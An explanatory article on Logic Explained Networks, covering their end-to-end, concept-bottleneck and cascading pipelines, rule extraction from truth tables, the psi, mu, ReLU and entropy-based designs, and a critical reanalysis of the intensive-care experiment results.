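# End-to-end, concept-bottleneck and cascading pipelines for Logic Explained Networks

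## What a Logic Explained Network is and the three ways to connect it

A Logic Explained Network (LEN) is a neural network whose inputs are properties people have names for, and whose predictions come with logic rules about those properties. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to give people reasons for a machine-learning model's predictions. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) presented the network and three ways to connect it to data and to other models: end-to-end, concept-bottleneck and cascading. The choice of connection, or pipeline, determines how much of the path from data to prediction the rules can explain.

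Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to predict which intensive care patients will survive, and it predicts that one patient will die. The doctor wants a reason in clinical terms, such as a stroke or an aggressive cancer, that she can check against the patient's chart and reject if it makes no medical sense. An ordinary deep network doesn't give her one, because it contains only a large set of numerical weights with no clinical meaning.

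Some explanation methods attach a score to each input feature. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one case and uses that model's weights as the importance of each feature. If stroke and old age both score high for this patient, the doctor still does not know whether the stroke alone was enough for the prediction or whether the classifier needed both. A logic rule would distinguish these cases, because the first would be "stroke OR old age" and the second "stroke AND old age".

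### Black boxes, concepts and rules

Ciravegna and colleagues define a black-box classifier as any classifier that cannot provide human-understandable explanations of its decisions. A LEN is a neural network, but it is not a black box under this definition because it can provide such explanations.

A concept is a property with a human-readable name and a score from 0 to 1. "Hooked bill" might have a score of 0.97 for one photograph of a bird and 0.02 for another. In a patient's record, "stroke" is either 1 or 0. A threshold, usually 0.5, turns each score into true or false, and a logic rule then combines these values with AND, OR and NOT.

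In a handbook chapter about their own method, Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks*, give a rule for patients in MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive-care records:

liver impairment AND NOT stroke AND NOT aggressive cancer ↔ recovers

The double arrow means "exactly when". (The rules are in first-order logic, which here only adds "for every patient x" at the front.) Negating both sides gives the rule the doctor in the example needs: a patient fails to recover exactly when the liver is *not* impaired, OR there was a stroke, OR there is an aggressive cancer. The stroke and cancer conditions look sensible, but the liver condition looks backwards, and a doctor should distrust it. The rule appears in the chapter only to illustrate the output format, but it also shows why readable rules are useful, since nobody could have spotted the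 same oddity in a matrix of weights. The 2021 preprint has a shorter example, "snow AND tree ↔ wolf", which would show that most wolves in the training photographs were in snowy woods.

Extracting such a rule from a trained network requires a separate procedure, which AIhub (2025) summarises as using truth tables.

### Notation

A LEN is a function f: C → E, where C = [0,1]^k and E = [0,1]^r. It takes k concept scores between 0 and 1 and returns r scores in the same range, and each output can have its own rule. X stands for the raw data, which may be rows of a table or the pixels of an image, and Y stands for the q class labels. In ordinary classification, r equals q because there is one output per class. When the network sorts cases into groups without labels, r is the number of groups instead.

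The letter g stands for a black-box classifier in two different roles. It can predict the classes directly from the data (g: X → Y), and a LEN may then try to explain it. It can also turn raw data into concept scores (g: X → C), which the LEN takes as input. The handbook chapter uses separate letters, b for a classifier that needs explaining and g for a network that supplies concepts.

### The three pipelines

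In the end-to-end pipeline, the features in the data are already concepts, so C = X and the LEN takes the data directly. It can work alone or alongside a black box that receives the same data. The concept-bottleneck pipeline is for data such as images, where a single feature (one pixel) means nothing to a reader. A black box first converts the image into concept scores, and the LEN predicts from those scores alone. In the preprint's running example, an image-recognition network predicts the visible attributes of a bird, and the LEN uses them to identify a black-footed albatross. The resulting rule explains "albatross" in terms of the attributes, but it does not explain how the black box got the attributes from the pixels. A cascading pipeline uses several LENs in sequence and no black box. Each LEN takes the previous one's output concepts as its input, so every step has rules.

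| Pipeline | What enters the LEN | Where the black box stands | Intended use | Objectives tested in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | The data themselves, whose features are already concepts | Absent, or in parallel on the same data | Classifying data with named features; explaining a classifier already in use | Interpretable classification; explaining a black box |
| Concept-bottleneck | Concept scores computed from raw data | Before the LEN | Images and other data without readable features | Interpretable classification; interpretable clustering |
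| Cascading | Concepts from the data, then the output concepts of the preceding LEN | Absent | Explaining a class through intermediate concepts, level by level | Interpretable classification |

For LENs, "end-to-end" means only that the network takes the data directly as input. In most writing on deep learning, the term describes training in which one optimisation adjusts every part of a system at once, from raw input to final output. According to the handbook chapter, a network g that supplies concepts can be trained jointly with the LEN that follows it. Most engineers would call that end-to-end training, but in the terms used here the system is still a concept bottleneck.

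Ciravegna and colleagues describe the three pipelines as instances of a general scheme that allows several others. In their general diagram, for example, a LEN can take some concepts from a neural network and others directly from the data. A hospital could use this to combine findings that a black box extracts from a scan with entries from the patient's chart. The handbook chapter groups its applications by data type (tables, text, images and graphs) rather than by pipeline, and has no heading for cascading. Tables and text need little more than rescaling into the range from 0 to 1, while images need a concept bottleneck, and for graphs a separate network generates the concepts.

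### Three objectives

The pipeline determines where the concepts come from. The training objective is chosen separately and determines what the rules describe. In each case, training combines a learning criterion, which rewards good predictions or good groups, with a parsimony criterion, which keeps the rules short by pushing the network to rely on few inputs.

For **interpretable classification**, the LEN trains on the true labels and makes the prediction itself. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −Σ yᵢ log fᵢ(c), where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss is about 0.11 if the network gives the correct class a score of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the score is 0.1. The rules then describe how the LEN's own decisions depend on the concepts.

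When the aim is **explaining a black box**, the black box's prediction g(x) replaces the true label y in the same formula. The LEN learns to copy the black box, including its mistakes. If g predicts death for a patient who lived, training pushes the LEN towards predicting death too. This is deliberate, because a doctor who relies on g needs to know why g makes mistakes. The black box continues to make the predictions.

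**Interpretable clustering** needs no labels. The LEN sorts cases into groups by their concept scores and gives a rule for each group. Training maximizes the mutual information H(f) − H(f|c), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(f) is high when the cases spread evenly over the groups, and H(f|c) is low when the network assigns each case to a group with high confidence. With two groups, an even and fully confident split gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Putting every case in one group gives 0 − 0 = 0, and giving both groups equal probability for every case gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the criterion rules out both of these useless solutions. The groups may still not match anything a person cares about, which is why the rules matter here too. For iris flowers, the handbook chapter gives "long petal AND NOT wide petal" as the sort of rule that describes a group.

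As the last column of the table shows, Ciravegna and colleagues did not test every pipeline with every objective, and they focused mostly on supervised classification. A good result for one pairing is at best weak evidence about another. For instance, a LEN that copies a black box faithfully on hospital records may not do so at the end of a cascade.

### Five measures

The network and the rule extracted from it are two different classifiers, and they can disagree. Suppose a LEN predicts whether each of 100 patients will live or die, and someone then applies the extracted rule to the same patients without using the network at all. The counts (invented for illustration) are these:

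| | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **LEN right** | 84 | 6 |
| **LEN wrong** | 2 | 8 |

*Model accuracy* is how often the network's predictions are right, here 84 + 6 = 90%. *Explanation accuracy* is how well the rule identifies the class when used alone as a classifier. The simplest measure is the share of patients the rule gets right, 84 + 2 = 86%. *Fidelity* is how often the rule agrees with the classifier it explains. With only two possible outcomes, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so fidelity is 84 + 8 = 92%.

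In a two-class task, model accuracy and explanation accuracy can differ by at most 100% minus fidelity, because only the patients on whom the rule and the network disagree can contribute to the difference. Here the gap is 4 points and the limit is 8. At 100% fidelity, the rule would make all the same mistakes as the network and so be equally accurate. High fidelity is therefore a reason to trust the rule as a description of the network, but not to trust what it implies about patients.

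When a LEN explains a black box, the preprint's "model accuracy" compares the LEN with the black box instead of with the true labels. If the black box is right about 93 of 100 patients and the LEN agrees with it on 95, the reported model accuracy is 95%. But the LEN could be right about anywhere from 88 to 98 patients, depending on how often the black box is right in the five cases where they disagree. This kind of model accuracy therefore does not belong in the same column as ordinary accuracy.

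*Complexity* is the number of terms in the rule when it is written as an OR of ANDs. The preprint's rule for recognising a human in a photograph, "(nose AND lips) OR (feet AND hair AND ears)", has a complexity of five. The count is meaningful only after the rule is simplified, because "(person AND nose) OR (NOT person AND nose)" has four terms but is equivalent to "nose".

*Consistency* is the extent to which the rules from repeated training runs use the same concepts. A low value should worry the doctor in the opening example even if every other measure looks good. If the rule from one run uses the stroke and the rule from the next, trained on almost the same data, uses the patient's age, both may predict well, but neither gives the doctor much of a reason for the prediction.

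### Where the scheme comes from

The scheme grew out of work at the University of Siena. Two 2020 conference papers, *A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Explanation* and *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning*, introduced what the Siena group now calls the ψ network, the most heavily restricted of its ready-made LENs. The August 2021 preprint generalised these networks into a family and described how users may connect them. The handbook chapter credits the concept-bottleneck arrangement to an earlier paper, from 2020, by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, who were not working with logic rules.

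The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) online in 2022 and in a volume in 2023. Its abstract matches the preprint's word for word. A 2023 workshop summary by Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, also titled *Logic Explained Networks*, reuses the preprint's diagram of the bird classifier and repeats its main claim. This suggests that the scheme stayed the same across versions, though identical abstracts don't show that every experimental figure did.

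The main claim is that LENs may classify better than established transparent models, such as decision trees and Bayesian rule lists (ordered lists of if-then rules), while giving more compact explanations. Against black boxes, the handbook chapter claims only that LENs come close to the best performance, so a hospital that replaced its black box with a LEN might still lose some accuracy.

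## How the network yields logic rules

All three pipelines extract rules from a trained LEN in the same way. The user runs data through the network, records which combinations of true and false concepts lead to a positive prediction, and writes them as a formula. This procedure is almost mechanical. Getting a formula short enough to read is harder, and LEN designs differ mainly in how they do this.

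### From predictions to a formula

Ciravegna and colleagues illustrate the procedure with XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs, c₁ and c₂, is true. XOR is a good test because c₂ determines whether a true c₁ makes the output true or false.

Here is a small network, invented for illustration, that approximates XOR:

f(c₁, c₂) = σ(10·|c₁ − c₂| − 2)

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and σ(0) = 0.5. The network's score is therefore above 0.5 whenever the two inputs differ by more than 0.2. Extraction then takes six steps:

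1. Run every case in the data through f. The preprint's two inputs, (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3), give σ(3) ≈ 0.95 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73.
2. Threshold the inputs and outputs at 0.5. The inputs become (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both outputs become 1.
3. Put the results in a table with one row per case.
4. Write each row with a positive output as an AND of its concepts, with NOT in front of the false ones.
5. Join the ANDs with OR, leaving out repeats.
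6. If many ANDs remain, keep the most frequent.

With two more inputs added to show the negative rows, the table looks like this:

| Input scores | c₁ | c₂ | Score from f | Output | Row as an AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | NOT c₁ AND c₂ |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 | c₁ AND NOT c₂ |
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | – |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 | – |

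The rule is "(NOT c₁ AND c₂) OR (c₁ AND NOT c₂)", which is XOR. The library for building LENs released in *PyTorch, Explain!* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) includes the same exercise, and its example network produces the same formula.

Ciravegna and colleagues call the table an *empirical* truth table. It has a row for each case in the data, so common combinations of inputs appear many times and some possible ones never appear, whereas a textbook truth table lists every possible combination once.

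A single AND explains one case, which is enough for a doctor asking about one patient. Someone auditing the classifier would want the OR of all the ANDs, because it describes the whole class. In a cascade, the user repeats the extraction for each LEN in turn.

The last step needs care because an AND that covers only one or two cases may reflect an outlier, and including it makes the rule longer without making it more general. The simplest remedy is to keep a fixed number of the most frequent ANDs. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, instead rank the ANDs by how many cases each one covers and add them one at a time, as long as the rule's accuracy on separate validation data improves. In their handbook chapter, Ciravegna and colleagues also mention an exhaustive search for the most accurate set, but the number of sets to test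 grows quickly, and 20 ANDs already have about a million subsets.

If the search selects ANDs by their agreement with the true labels, which is how explanation accuracy is defined, it can discard an AND that describes the network correctly but the patients badly. The resulting rule classifies patients more accurately but describes the network less faithfully.

### The loss behind "exactly when"

Training has to make the network's positive predictions coincide with the class, so that the rule can carry a double arrow. For one output f and its label y, the loss is cross-entropy, summed over the cases c in the data:

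L = −Σ [ y(c) log f(c) + (1 − y(c)) log(1 − f(c)) ]

The first term is large when a member of the class gets a low score, and the second is large when a non-member gets a high one. Penalizing both mistakes justifies the phrase "exactly when". The shorter formula in the previous section has only the first term, which is enough when the scores for all classes must add up to 1. If each output is independent, the second term is necessary, because otherwise a network could give every case a score of 1 and incur no penalty.

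The preprint's version of this formula is missing the minus sign at the front. Minimizing the formula as printed would train the network to be wrong, because for a case with label 1 it gives a lower value for a bad score than for a good one. The same sign is missing from the preprint's loss for copying a black box and from the cross-entropy in the handbook chapter. The misprint probably did not affect the experiments, since the code example at the end of the preprint uses a standard library function for binary cross-entropy, which has the correct sign.

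Ciravegna and colleagues also give two one-way hinge losses. The first, Σ max(0, y − f), penalizes only scores that are too low and yields "class → rule". The second, Σ max(0, f − y), penalizes only scores that are too high and yields "rule → class". The first loss would be zero for a network that always outputs 1, and the second would be zero for one that always outputs 0, so both need extra constraints on the network. All the supervised experiments in the preprint used cross-entropy.

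The double arrow covers every possible combination of concepts, but training cannot guarantee that the relationship holds for all of them. The loss compares the network with the labels only on the training cases, and Ciravegna and colleagues explicitly assume that the relationship extends to the rest. When a rule misclassifies a patient, the error may come from the network or from the extraction.

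### Why the rules need few inputs

The intensive-care data have 90 input features. Without any reduction, every AND in the rule would have 90 terms, and there would be 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) possible combinations for roughly 40,000 admissions. Nearly every patient would probably have a unique combination, and the rule would be a list of the patients in the training data who died. It would also fail on new patients, because any combination not in the list counts as false.

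If the network depends on only five features, there are 32 combinations, and most are likely to occur many times. Each AND then has five terms, and its frequency is informative. Barbiero and colleagues put the limit for lay readers at about nine terms. They take this number from psychological research on short-term memory and did not test it on people reading rules.

Most of the designs use a penalty and a pruning step to yield logic rules. The usual penalty is λ‖W‖₁, known as L1 regularization, where ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and λ is a constant that sets the penalty's strength. The penalty shrinks unimportant weights towards zero, and pruning then removes the weakest connections. The preprint's three ready-made designs, the ψ (psi), μ (mu) and ReLU networks, prune at different places. Barbiero and colleagues' entropy-based network replaces pruning with a different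 mechanism.

### The ψ network: few connections per neuron

In a ψ network, each neuron may keep only a few incoming connections. Ciravegna and colleagues suggest between two and nine. Halfway through training, pruning removes the connections with the smallest weights until every neuron is within the limit. The remaining weights adjust during the second half of training. A strong L1 penalty applies to every layer.

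Every neuron also uses the sigmoid function, so its output lies between 0 and 1 and the extraction procedure can treat it as true or false. Unlike the other designs, this design therefore yields a rule for each neuron, including the hidden ones between input and output. For XOR, one hidden neuron might learn h₁ = "NOT c₁ AND c₂" and another h₂ = "c₁ AND NOT c₂", with the output neuron learning "h₁ OR h₂". Substituting the first two into the third gives the full rule.

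The drawback is that the procedure has to threshold at every layer. A hidden score of 0.45 counts as false, just like a score of 0.05, even though the next layer may respond very differently to them. The handbook chapter notes that these approximation errors add up from layer to layer. It suggests extracting the rule directly from the inputs and the final output instead, but this loses the rules for individual neurons, which are the main reason to use a ψ network.

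### The μ network: fewer concepts for the whole network

A μ network removes whole input concepts and leaves the hidden layers intact. For each concept, the procedure computes the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the weights on its outgoing connections. It then divides each norm by the largest one and discards every concept that scores below a threshold, which Ciravegna and colleagues set at 0.5. If three concepts had norms of 4, 3 and 1, their scores would be 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and the third concept would be discarded.

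Pruning again happens halfway through training, so the network learns to work without the removed concepts. By the end of training, it depends only on the concepts that can appear in its rule. Nothing restricts the hidden layers, so a μ network can learn nearly as much as an ordinary network, but its hidden neurons have no rules.

All the outputs of a μ network share the same remaining concepts. This is a problem when classifying 200 bird species, because the features that identify an albatross are useless for a hummingbird. Ciravegna and colleagues avoid this by training a separate small μ network for each class.

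### The ReLU network: a separate reduction for each case

The ReLU network takes its name from the rectified linear unit, a neuron that passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs 0. The XOR network above is of this kind, because |c₁ − c₂| equals ReLU(c₁ − c₂) + ReLU(c₂ − c₁), which takes two hidden neurons. For the input (0.2, 0.7), the first of these outputs 0 and drops out. What remains is

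f(c) = σ(10(c₂ − c₁) − 2)

This has a weight of −10 on c₁ and +10 on c₂. For (0.6, 0.3), the other neuron drops out and the signs reverse.

The same method works for a network of any depth. Once the inactive neurons are removed, every hidden layer is a linear function plus a constant, and composing such functions gives another function of the same form. For two layers, W₂(W₁c + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)c + (W₂b₁ + b₂). So for any one case the network is equivalent to σ(Ŵc + b̂), and the size of each weight in Ŵ measures how much each concept matters for that case. The AND for that case includes only the concepts with the largest weights.

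This happens after training and on a simplified copy, so the network keeps all its connections and accuracy. But each AND comes from a description of the network that may hold only near one case. Suppose the reduction for an elderly patient gives a large weight to "stroke" and small weights to everything else. The AND is then just "stroke", which also covers every young stroke patient, even if the network predicts that most of them will live. A mild L1 penalty makes the network more likely to treat similar cases alike but doesn't remove the problem.

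### The entropy-based network: concepts in competition

In Barbiero and colleagues' design, each class has its own copy of the first layer, and within it the concepts compete for influence. The calculation for one class goes as follows:

- γⱼ = ‖Wⱼ‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights on the connections leaving concept j
- αⱼ = e^(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ e^(γₗ/τ), a softmax, which turns the γ values into positive shares that add up to 1
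- α̃ⱼ = αⱼ / maxᵤ αᵤ, which rescales the shares so that the largest is 1
- c̃ⱼ = α̃ⱼcⱼ, the input that the rest of the network receives

The rule for the class includes concept j only if α̃ⱼ is at least 0.5. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how quickly α̃ⱼ falls as γⱼ drops below the largest γ. Suppose three concepts have γ values of 3, 2.8 and 0.5. With τ = 0.7, the value Barbiero and colleagues used for the hospital and bird data, the α̃ values are 1, 0.75 and 0.03, so the rule excludes the third concept. With τ = 5, which they used for their other two tasks, the same γ values give 1, 0.96 and 0.61, so the rule includes all three. More generally, the formulas imply that a concept stays in the rule only if its γ is within τ·ln 2, or about 0.69τ, of the largest.

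The loss adds a penalty on the entropy of the shares, summed over the classes i:

L = cross-entropy + λ Σᵢ H(αⁱ), where H(α) = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

H is 0 when one concept has the entire share and reaches its maximum, log k, when all k concepts have equal shares. Training therefore favours solutions where a few concepts dominate each class.

Barbiero and colleagues compared the entropy penalty with L1 on a toy problem with eight training rows and four features. The two targets were the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and the OR of x₃ and x₄. With the new first layer but an L1 penalty, the network still gave x₃ a score α̃ of about 0.99 for the XOR target, which does not depend on x₃. With the entropy penalty, the scores of the irrelevant features fell to nearly zero and the extracted rules were correct. The problem was tiny and free of noise, and they trained the network until it fitted the data completely, so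 the result shows that the penalty can isolate the right concepts but not how often it does so on real data.

The settings of λ and τ also need some care. Barbiero and colleagues tried twelve combinations on their data about democracies. The network's accuracy stayed between 94.1% and 94.9%, but the accuracy of the rules ranged from 85.5% to 90.2%. They described the effect on the rules as minor, but someone who tuned the network only for its own accuracy could easily end up with one of the worse rules.

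### Why a rule can disagree with its own network

The explanations extracted from a LEN do not always match its predictions, even when the LEN is itself the classifier. Ciravegna and colleagues write that the match will be perfect in this case, but their own measurements contradict this. A LEN takes graded scores as input, while its rule takes only true or false, so differences between scores on the same side of the threshold cannot change the rule's output.

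The XOR network and its rule can disagree in both directions. For the input (0.45, 0.55), the two scores differ by only 0.1, and the network's output is σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, which means "no", but the thresholded input is (0, 1) and the rule gives "yes". For (0.6, 0.95), the network's output is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, which means "yes", but the thresholded input is (1, 1) and the rule gives "no".

The truth table cannot fix this. The inputs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.45, 0.55) both become (0, 1), but the output is positive for one and negative for the other. The procedure builds its ANDs from positive rows, so "NOT c₁ AND c₂" goes into the rule despite the contradicting case. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that different inputs can become identical in this way and suggest splitting a concept into finer ones, such as "large" into "fairly large" and "very large". This brings the rule closer to the network's behavior,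 but the extra concepts make the rule longer.

Collisions do little harm when nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. They matter more when a black box supplies the concepts and its intermediate scores carry information that the concepts' names don't describe.

Thresholding the inputs cannot be the only cause of disagreement, though. In the intensive-care data, features such as age enter as yes-or-no categories like "high age", so thresholding them changes nothing. Yet this is the task on which all four designs had their lowest fidelity. There are at least three other ways for a rule and its network to part company:

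- The rule may omit a concept that still affects the network. In an entropy-based network, a concept with α̃ = 0.4 is absent from the rule, but the network still receives 40% of its score. A ReLU network likewise keeps every concept it had. A μ network avoids this problem because it loses the pruned concepts for good.
- The last step of extraction may have dropped an AND because it was rare or did not improve accuracy.
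- A new case may have a combination of concepts that never occurred in the data. The rule is then false by default, while the network still computes a score and may well give a positive answer.

### What each design trades away

The preprint reports fidelity on the same four supervised tasks that Barbiero and colleagues used: the intensive-care records, the data about democracies, handwritten digits and photographs of birds. The ranges run from the worst task to the best.

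| Design | What it cuts | Fidelity of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| ψ network | Most connections into every neuron | 52–77% |
| ReLU network | Weak concepts, case by case, for extraction only | 76–99.9% |
| μ network | Weak concepts, from the network itself | 88–99.8% |
| Entropy-based network | Weak concepts, class by class | 79–99.9% |

Decision trees and Bayesian rule lists score 100% by construction, because their rules make the predictions. The ψ network's 52% on a two-class task means that its rules match its predictions hardly more often than a coin toss would, so it fails at what it was designed to do. Ciravegna and colleagues say that its severe pruning leads to poor classification. Their figures suggest that the network predicted reasonably well and that the rules were mostly at fault, since the network's own accuracy was never more than three percentage points below the ReLU network's.

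Of the other two designs in the preprint, the μ network has the better worst case, and its rules were shorter than the ReLU network's on three of the four tasks. The entropy-based network's weakness is consistency, which was below 50% on three of the four tasks, while the μ network scored above 70% on two of those three.

The same trade-off between fidelity and rule length appears in later work on other kinds of network. *LogicXGNN* (2025), a method for networks that classify graphs such as molecules or social networks, has an adjustable depth that lets the user choose between more faithful and simpler rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reports the number of rules alongside their fidelity to a graph classifier. Short, faithful rules are easiest to get when the classes themselves have a short description. On synthetic graphs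 with a few repeated patterns, the paper's method and its competitor both reached perfect fidelity, with six and four rules respectively, but both had lower fidelity on Citeseer, a real citation network.

To weigh the accuracy of the network against the accuracy of its rule, Ciravegna and colleagues use the Pareto frontier. A method is on the frontier if no other method is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. They report that the μ and ReLU networks were on the frontier in every task. The ReLU network had the highest model accuracy every time, which is enough to put it there. The claim does not hold for the μ network if one goes by the averages in their own tables:

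| Data about democracies | Model accuracy | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| μ network | 90.4% | 88.2% |
| ReLU network | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Bayesian rule list | 91.2% | 91.2% |

The other two methods beat the μ network on both measures. On the digits, the μ network ties with the ReLU network on explanation accuracy and is 0.05 points behind on model accuracy, so whether it is on the frontier there depends on rounding.

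Being on the frontier is a fairly weak distinction. A method that is best on one measure is on the frontier however badly it does on the other, and Bayesian rule lists are also there in three of the four tasks. The comparison also leaves out length, and on the digits the rule lists averaged more than 1,300 terms.

Barbiero and colleagues plot rule length against rule error and state that the entropy-based network is always on the frontier. Their appendix has an exception to this claim too. On the digits, a decision tree's rules were both slightly shorter (47.5 terms against 50) and slightly more accurate (99.74% against 99.62%).

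## End-to-end: the network as the only classifier

The simplest end-to-end pipeline has no black box. The features serve as the concepts (C = X) and the outputs are the classes (E = Y), so the rule covers every step from data to prediction. Ciravegna and colleagues recommend it when a transparent classifier matters most and the user can accept some loss of accuracy.

Few real datasets satisfy the condition C = X, which requires named features with values between 0 and 1. Much of the work in this pipeline therefore comes before training.

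### Turning features into concepts

A yes-or-no entry such as "stroke" needs no conversion. For a measurement such as blood pressure, Ciravegna and colleagues divide the range into five bands: very low, low, normal, high and very high. Each band becomes a separate concept, and each patient has a 1 for one band and a 0 for the other four (one-hot encoding).

They also suggest comparing a measurement with a reference. Gene expression data, for instance, measure how active each gene is in a tissue sample. The raw number means little to most readers, but a researcher can compare it with the level in a control group. If a gene has a level of 8.1 in the patient and 5.0 in the controls (invented figures), the concept "more active than in controls" is true. The threshold has a biological meaning, but levels of 5.1 and 50 both become 1. A gene far below the reference gets the same 0 as a gene exactly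 at it, unless the user adds a second concept for "less active than in controls".

*PyTorch, Explain! A Python library for Logic Explained Networks* describes a simpler option, rescaling each feature to the range from 0 to 1. If blood pressures run from 60 to 200, a pressure of 130 becomes 0.5. The network can then use every difference between patients, but the extraction procedure still applies its threshold, so the rule can only distinguish pressures above 130 from those below. Rescaling therefore favors the network's accuracy over the rule's fidelity to the network. Binning does the opposite, because it discards detail before training and so gives the network and the rule the same reduced information.

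### One patient, from record to rule

Here are four entries from the record of an invented patient, with invented limits for the bands:

| Entry | Raw value | Bands | Concept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 84 | Very low (under 70), low (70–89), normal (90–139), high (140–179), very high (180 and over) | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Age | 76 | Low (under 45), normal (45–74), high (75 and over) | 0, 0, 1 |
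| Stroke | Yes | – | 1 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | No | – | 0 |

The four entries become ten concepts. The LEN takes these, along with the rest of the record, and returns a score for each outcome. If it scores death at 0.81 and recovery at 0.22, it predicts death.

Suppose the LEN is a μ network and pruning has removed every concept except stroke, high age and atrial fibrillation. The AND for this patient is "stroke AND high age AND NOT atrial fibrillation". Ciravegna and colleagues give the same rule for death as an example of the μ network's output. Blood pressure was pruned, so a doctor can conclude that a different blood pressure would not have changed the prediction.

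Binning has discarded a good deal of information by this point. The patient has the same age concepts as a 95-year-old, who is 19 years older, but different ones from a 74-year-old, who is only two years younger.

The encoding also loses the order of the bands. Any two blood pressure bands differ in exactly two of the five positions, so "low" is no closer to "very low" than to "very high". The network has to learn the order from the patient data, which is hard if a band is rare. Finer bands would preserve more of the measurement, but each would contain fewer patients. The rules would also get longer, because "below normal" already takes two terms ("very low OR low").

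Some named bands also have no useful meaning. Barbiero and colleagues print rules from their comparison methods that contain the terms "NOT hour_icu_intime_normal" and "NOT service_num_normal". Judging by their names, the first feature appears to be the hour of admission and the second a code for a hospital service. Dividing these columns into low, normal and high produces valid inputs, but a "normal" service code has no medical meaning.

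### The intensive-care experiment

Ciravegna and colleagues tested this pipeline on MIMIC-II, which covers 32,536 people and 40,426 intensive-care admissions at one hospital. They removed the free text and binned blood pressure, which gave 90 features. The task was to predict whether a patient would have recovered or died 28 days after admission. They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the patients into ten groups and testing on each in turn after training on the other nine.

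| Method | Model accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Fidelity | Terms in the rule | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ network | 80.00% | 71.84% | 88.37% | 15.8 | 71% |
| ReLU network | 80.11% | 70.28% | 75.62% | 39.5 | 54% |
| ψ network | 77.19% | 49.51% | 51.63% | 20.6 | 28% |
| Decision tree | 77.53% | 69.15% | 100% | 66.6 | 40% |
| Bayesian rule list | 76.40% | 70.59% | 100% | 57.7 | 30% |

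The μ network did best overall. Its model accuracy was almost the highest, and its rules were the most accurate, the shortest and the most consistent. Whether these differences mean much depends on how many patients there were and how many died.

The experiment used only some of the 40,426 admissions, and the results suggest that it used 890 patients. Barbiero and colleagues, who used the same database, dropped every record with a missing value, but neither paper's description of the data gives the number that remained. Ciravegna and colleagues report eight different model accuracies for MIMIC-II, including those from a companion task with a black box. To two decimal places, all eight percentages match a whole number of patients out of 890. For example, 80.00% is 712 patients, 80.11% is 713, and 77.53% is 690. Ten test groups of 89 patients would produce this pattern, which is very unlikely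 to arise by chance.

If so, the μ network's lead over the decision tree is 22 patients. The paper gives margins of ±0.95 points for the μ network and ±1.45 for the tree. It calls them standard deviations, but they must be standard errors, because accuracy on groups of only 89 patients would vary by about four points through sampling alone. Barbiero and colleagues also call the identical figure for the tree a standard error. If we treat the two results as independent, the lead of 2.5 points is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. Both methods were tested on the same patients, so a patient-by-patient comparison might show whether it is, but the paper doesn't include one.

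**What explanation accuracy measures.** The decision tree's two accuracies ought to be equal, since its fidelity is 100%, yet the table gives 77.53% for one and 69.15% for the other. The explanation is that the columns use different measures. Barbiero and colleagues define explanation accuracy as the average of the F1 scores for the classes. For one class,

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

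where "correct" counts the members of the class that the rule identifies. The two papers have the same explanation accuracies for the tree, the rule list and the ψ network, so Ciravegna and colleagues evidently used this measure too. One therefore can't subtract the μ network's 71.84% from its 80.00% and conclude that relying on the rule instead of the network would cost eight points.

**The share who died.** If 20% of the patients died, a classifier that predicted recovery for everyone would also be right 80% of the time. The papers' descriptions of the data don't give the share, but the F1 scores put limits on it. The tree was wrong about 200 of the 890 patients. If it correctly predicted d deaths, its average F1 score was

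½ × [ d/(d + 100) + (690 − d)/(790 − d) ]

This equals 69.15% when d is about 113, assuming that deaths were rarer than recoveries. The tree's 200 errors could all have been false alarms or all have been missed deaths, so between 113 and 313 patients died. The same calculation for the Bayesian rule list gives between 142 and 352. Both ranges can hold only if the number was between 142 and 313, or 16% to 35% of the patients. (These are rough figures, because the reported F1 scores are averages over the test groups.)

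Predicting recovery for everyone would therefore have been right for between 65% and 84% of patients, so the best LENs' 80% accuracy could be far better than this baseline or slightly worse. Always predicting recovery gives an F1 score of 0 for death, so its average F1 score across the two outcomes cannot exceed 50%. The μ network's rules score well above that, at 72%, but the ψ network's rules score 49.5%, which gives no evidence that the network learned anything useful.

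### What the rules look like

Ciravegna and colleagues present the three-term rule for death as one of the best, and it is much shorter than the μ network's average of 15.8 terms. Taken literally, it implies that nobody dies without having had a stroke and that an old stroke patient with atrial fibrillation survives, both of which a doctor would reject. The ψ network's rule, "stroke OR normal first BUN OR high first SAPS", is worse. BUN is a blood test of kidney function and SAPS is a severity score, so this rule predicts death from a normal kidney test alone.

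The length of a rule also depends on the bands. The Bayesian rule list's rule for death contains "high age AND NOT low age", where the second term adds nothing because no patient can be in both bands. It still counts toward the rule's length unless the simplification procedure accounts for the bands being mutually exclusive.

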